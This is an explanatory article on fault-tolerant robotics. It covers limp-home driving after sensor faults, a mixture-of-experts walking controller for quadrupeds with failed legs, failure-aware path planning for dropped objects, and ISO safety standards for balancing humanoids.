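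A car can compensate for a weakened sensor by slowing down. Suppose a fault cuts the distance at which the car can detect obstacles from 100 metres to 30. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car could stop within 100 metres from about 114 kilometres an hour, but within 30 metres only from 58 or less. SAE International allows for such a "limp-home mode" while a car is on its way to a minimal risk condition. But the car has to detect that its range has shrunk, and a car moving at 58 kilometres an hour on a motorway is itself a hazard.

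Most four-legged robots have no spare leg, so they have to walk differently after a fault. If a robot's feet are at the corners of a rectangle and its centre of mass is over the middle, losing the left front leg leaves a triangle of feet with one edge directly under the centre of mass. A slight push towards the failed leg then topples the robot. To stand securely, it has to shift its weight towards the right hind foot, and when it lifts another foot to take a step, only two feet are left to support it.

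Writing such movements by hand for every possible fault would take too long, so engineers often let a controller learn them in simulation. They simulate faults, such as a dead motor, and reward the controller when the robot keeps moving in the right direction.

### A walking controller with a specialist for each fault

A single neural network trained in this way has to learn very different movements. A healthy four-legged robot trots, but one with two dead hind legs has to drag itself along. Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, instead trained a separate small network, or expert, for each condition. Their controller works in three steps:

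1. A fault-detection network reads a short history of joint angles, joint speeds and body movements, and estimates which legs have failed. It needs a history because a single reading is often ambiguous. A leg that is not moving may be dead or simply bearing weight.
2. Another network estimates how fast the robot is moving. Standard methods rely on assumptions about which feet are touching the ground, and these can fail when the robot's body is dragging.
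3. The controller activates the expert for the estimated fault, and that expert commands the joints.

Turrisi and colleagues compared this controller with a single network in simulations of the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. They tested both with no fault, a dead left front leg, a dead left hind leg and two dead hind legs. Across 8,192 simulated robots, the two controllers scored about the same without a fault. The experts did better with one dead leg, and their advantage was largest with two. A version with 32 units in each layer performed about as well as a single network with 128, which matters for spacecraft and other machines with little computing power.

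The scores are total training rewards, which combine speed, posture, smoothness and other measures, so they do not directly measure how often the robots fell. Turrisi and colleagues do not say whether the single network received the fault estimate. If it did not, part of the experts' advantage may have come from that extra information rather than from the separate networks.

The researchers then tested the controller on a real Go2. It crossed rocky ground with all its legs working, dragged itself back over flat ground with both hind legs switched off, and crossed the rocks again on three legs. The method can therefore work outside simulation, but the test used one robot on one course, and the researchers created the faults by deactivating whole legs. A worn motor that still delivers 70% of its torque might be harder to classify and need a different way of walking.

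No accuracy is given for the fault detector, although everything else depends on it. If it misses a dead leg, the robot may put its weight on that leg and fall. If it raises a false alarm, a healthy robot will limp, and a technician who sees the limp will naturally look for a fault in the leg rather than in the detector. The detector also has to be quick, since the humanoid in the earlier example had well under a second before its fall became hard to stop.

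The number of experts could also become a problem, because each one learns only from robots with its own fault. Turrisi and colleagues used more than 16,384 parallel simulations for four conditions, or about 4,096 each. At that rate, a four-legged robot in which up to two whole legs can fail would need about 45,000 simulations to cover its 11 conditions. A robot with 12 motors that can fail singly or in pairs has 79 conditions and would need about 324,000. Using the symmetry between left and right would reduce these numbers, but including degrees of wear would increase them.

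### Planning for a failure nobody can prevent

Some faults leave a robot no time to adapt. If a gripper suddenly loses its hold on a cup, the robot cannot catch it, but it could have chosen a route on which a dropped cup would do little damage. Nguyen and colleagues, whose household simulator injects such faults, propose a way to plan these routes. For each point on a path, the robot multiplies the chance that a failure would harm a nearby object by the severity of that harm. It adds up the results and combines the total with a penalty for the movement itself.

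The method estimates the chance of harm from how much the carried object, seen from above, overlaps with whatever is below it. If half of a cup's outline is over a laptop, the chance is at least 50%. If the laptop has a severity of 10, that point on the path adds 5 to the path's total penalty.

Nguyen and colleagues tested four paths for a simulated arm that lifted one object over a table and placed it on another. They ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance that the arm would drop the object, so each path had about 15 drops. The last column below adds the harm observed in these runs to the penalty for movement.

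| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Predicted total | Observed harm | Total with observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.35 | 1.91 | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.43 | 1.71 | 5.60 | 6.88 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 1.72 | 0.40 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 0.24 | 2.19 | 0.27 | 2.23 |

The method correctly identified the safest and most dangerous paths, but the observed harm was about 10 times the prediction on path 1 and about 13 times on path 2. A robot that chose by the predicted totals would take path 2, which caused the most damage, over path 3, which was almost as short and far safer.

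The predicted harm assumes that a failure occurs, while the observed harm is averaged over all 60 runs, most of which had no drop. The gap between them is therefore larger than the two figures suggest. An average of 5.6 over all runs means about 22 for each drop, more than twice the highest severity of any single object. The falling object must therefore have hit several things or hit the same thing repeatedly, perhaps by bouncing or rolling, which the view from above does not take into account.

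The experiment covered only dropped objects, and the researchers set in advance how serious it would be to drop each one. A robot in a real home would have to recognise for itself that a laptop is more fragile than a cushion. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on the simulator's other faults, such as power loss.

### Safety standards for robots that balance

Factory safety standards fit balancing robots badly. An emergency stop has to end with the power off, which can make a humanoid fall. A category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, would let it keep its balance but does not count as an emergency stop.

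In 2025, ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard meant to cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which stay upright only by continually correcting their balance, whether on legs or wheels. It was still a working draft that year. ISO standards often take about three years to write, so publication before 2028 would be fairly quick. Because the standard is limited to industrial robots, it would not by itself settle the rules for humanoids in homes.

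The balance requirement may be the hardest to write. If a fall can injure someone, keeping the robot upright is a safety function. Performance level d, a common requirement for factory robots, allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. A humanoid that fell once every 1,000 hours would miss this by a factor of 1,000 if every fall were dangerous. Engineers have no accepted way to calculate such a rate for a learned walking controller, so they would have to measure it. Even if the robot never fell, they would need about three million hours of testing to be 95% confident that the rate was below one per million hours.

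Until a controller can meet such a target, keeping people at a distance protects them more reliably. A robot 1.8 metres tall that walks at 1.5 metres per second and takes a second to fall could land up to about 3.3 metres ahead, and farther if it stumbles first. Any fence, or any sensor that slows the robot when someone approaches, would have to allow for that distance. With a sensor, the robot would also have to stay upright as it slowed.
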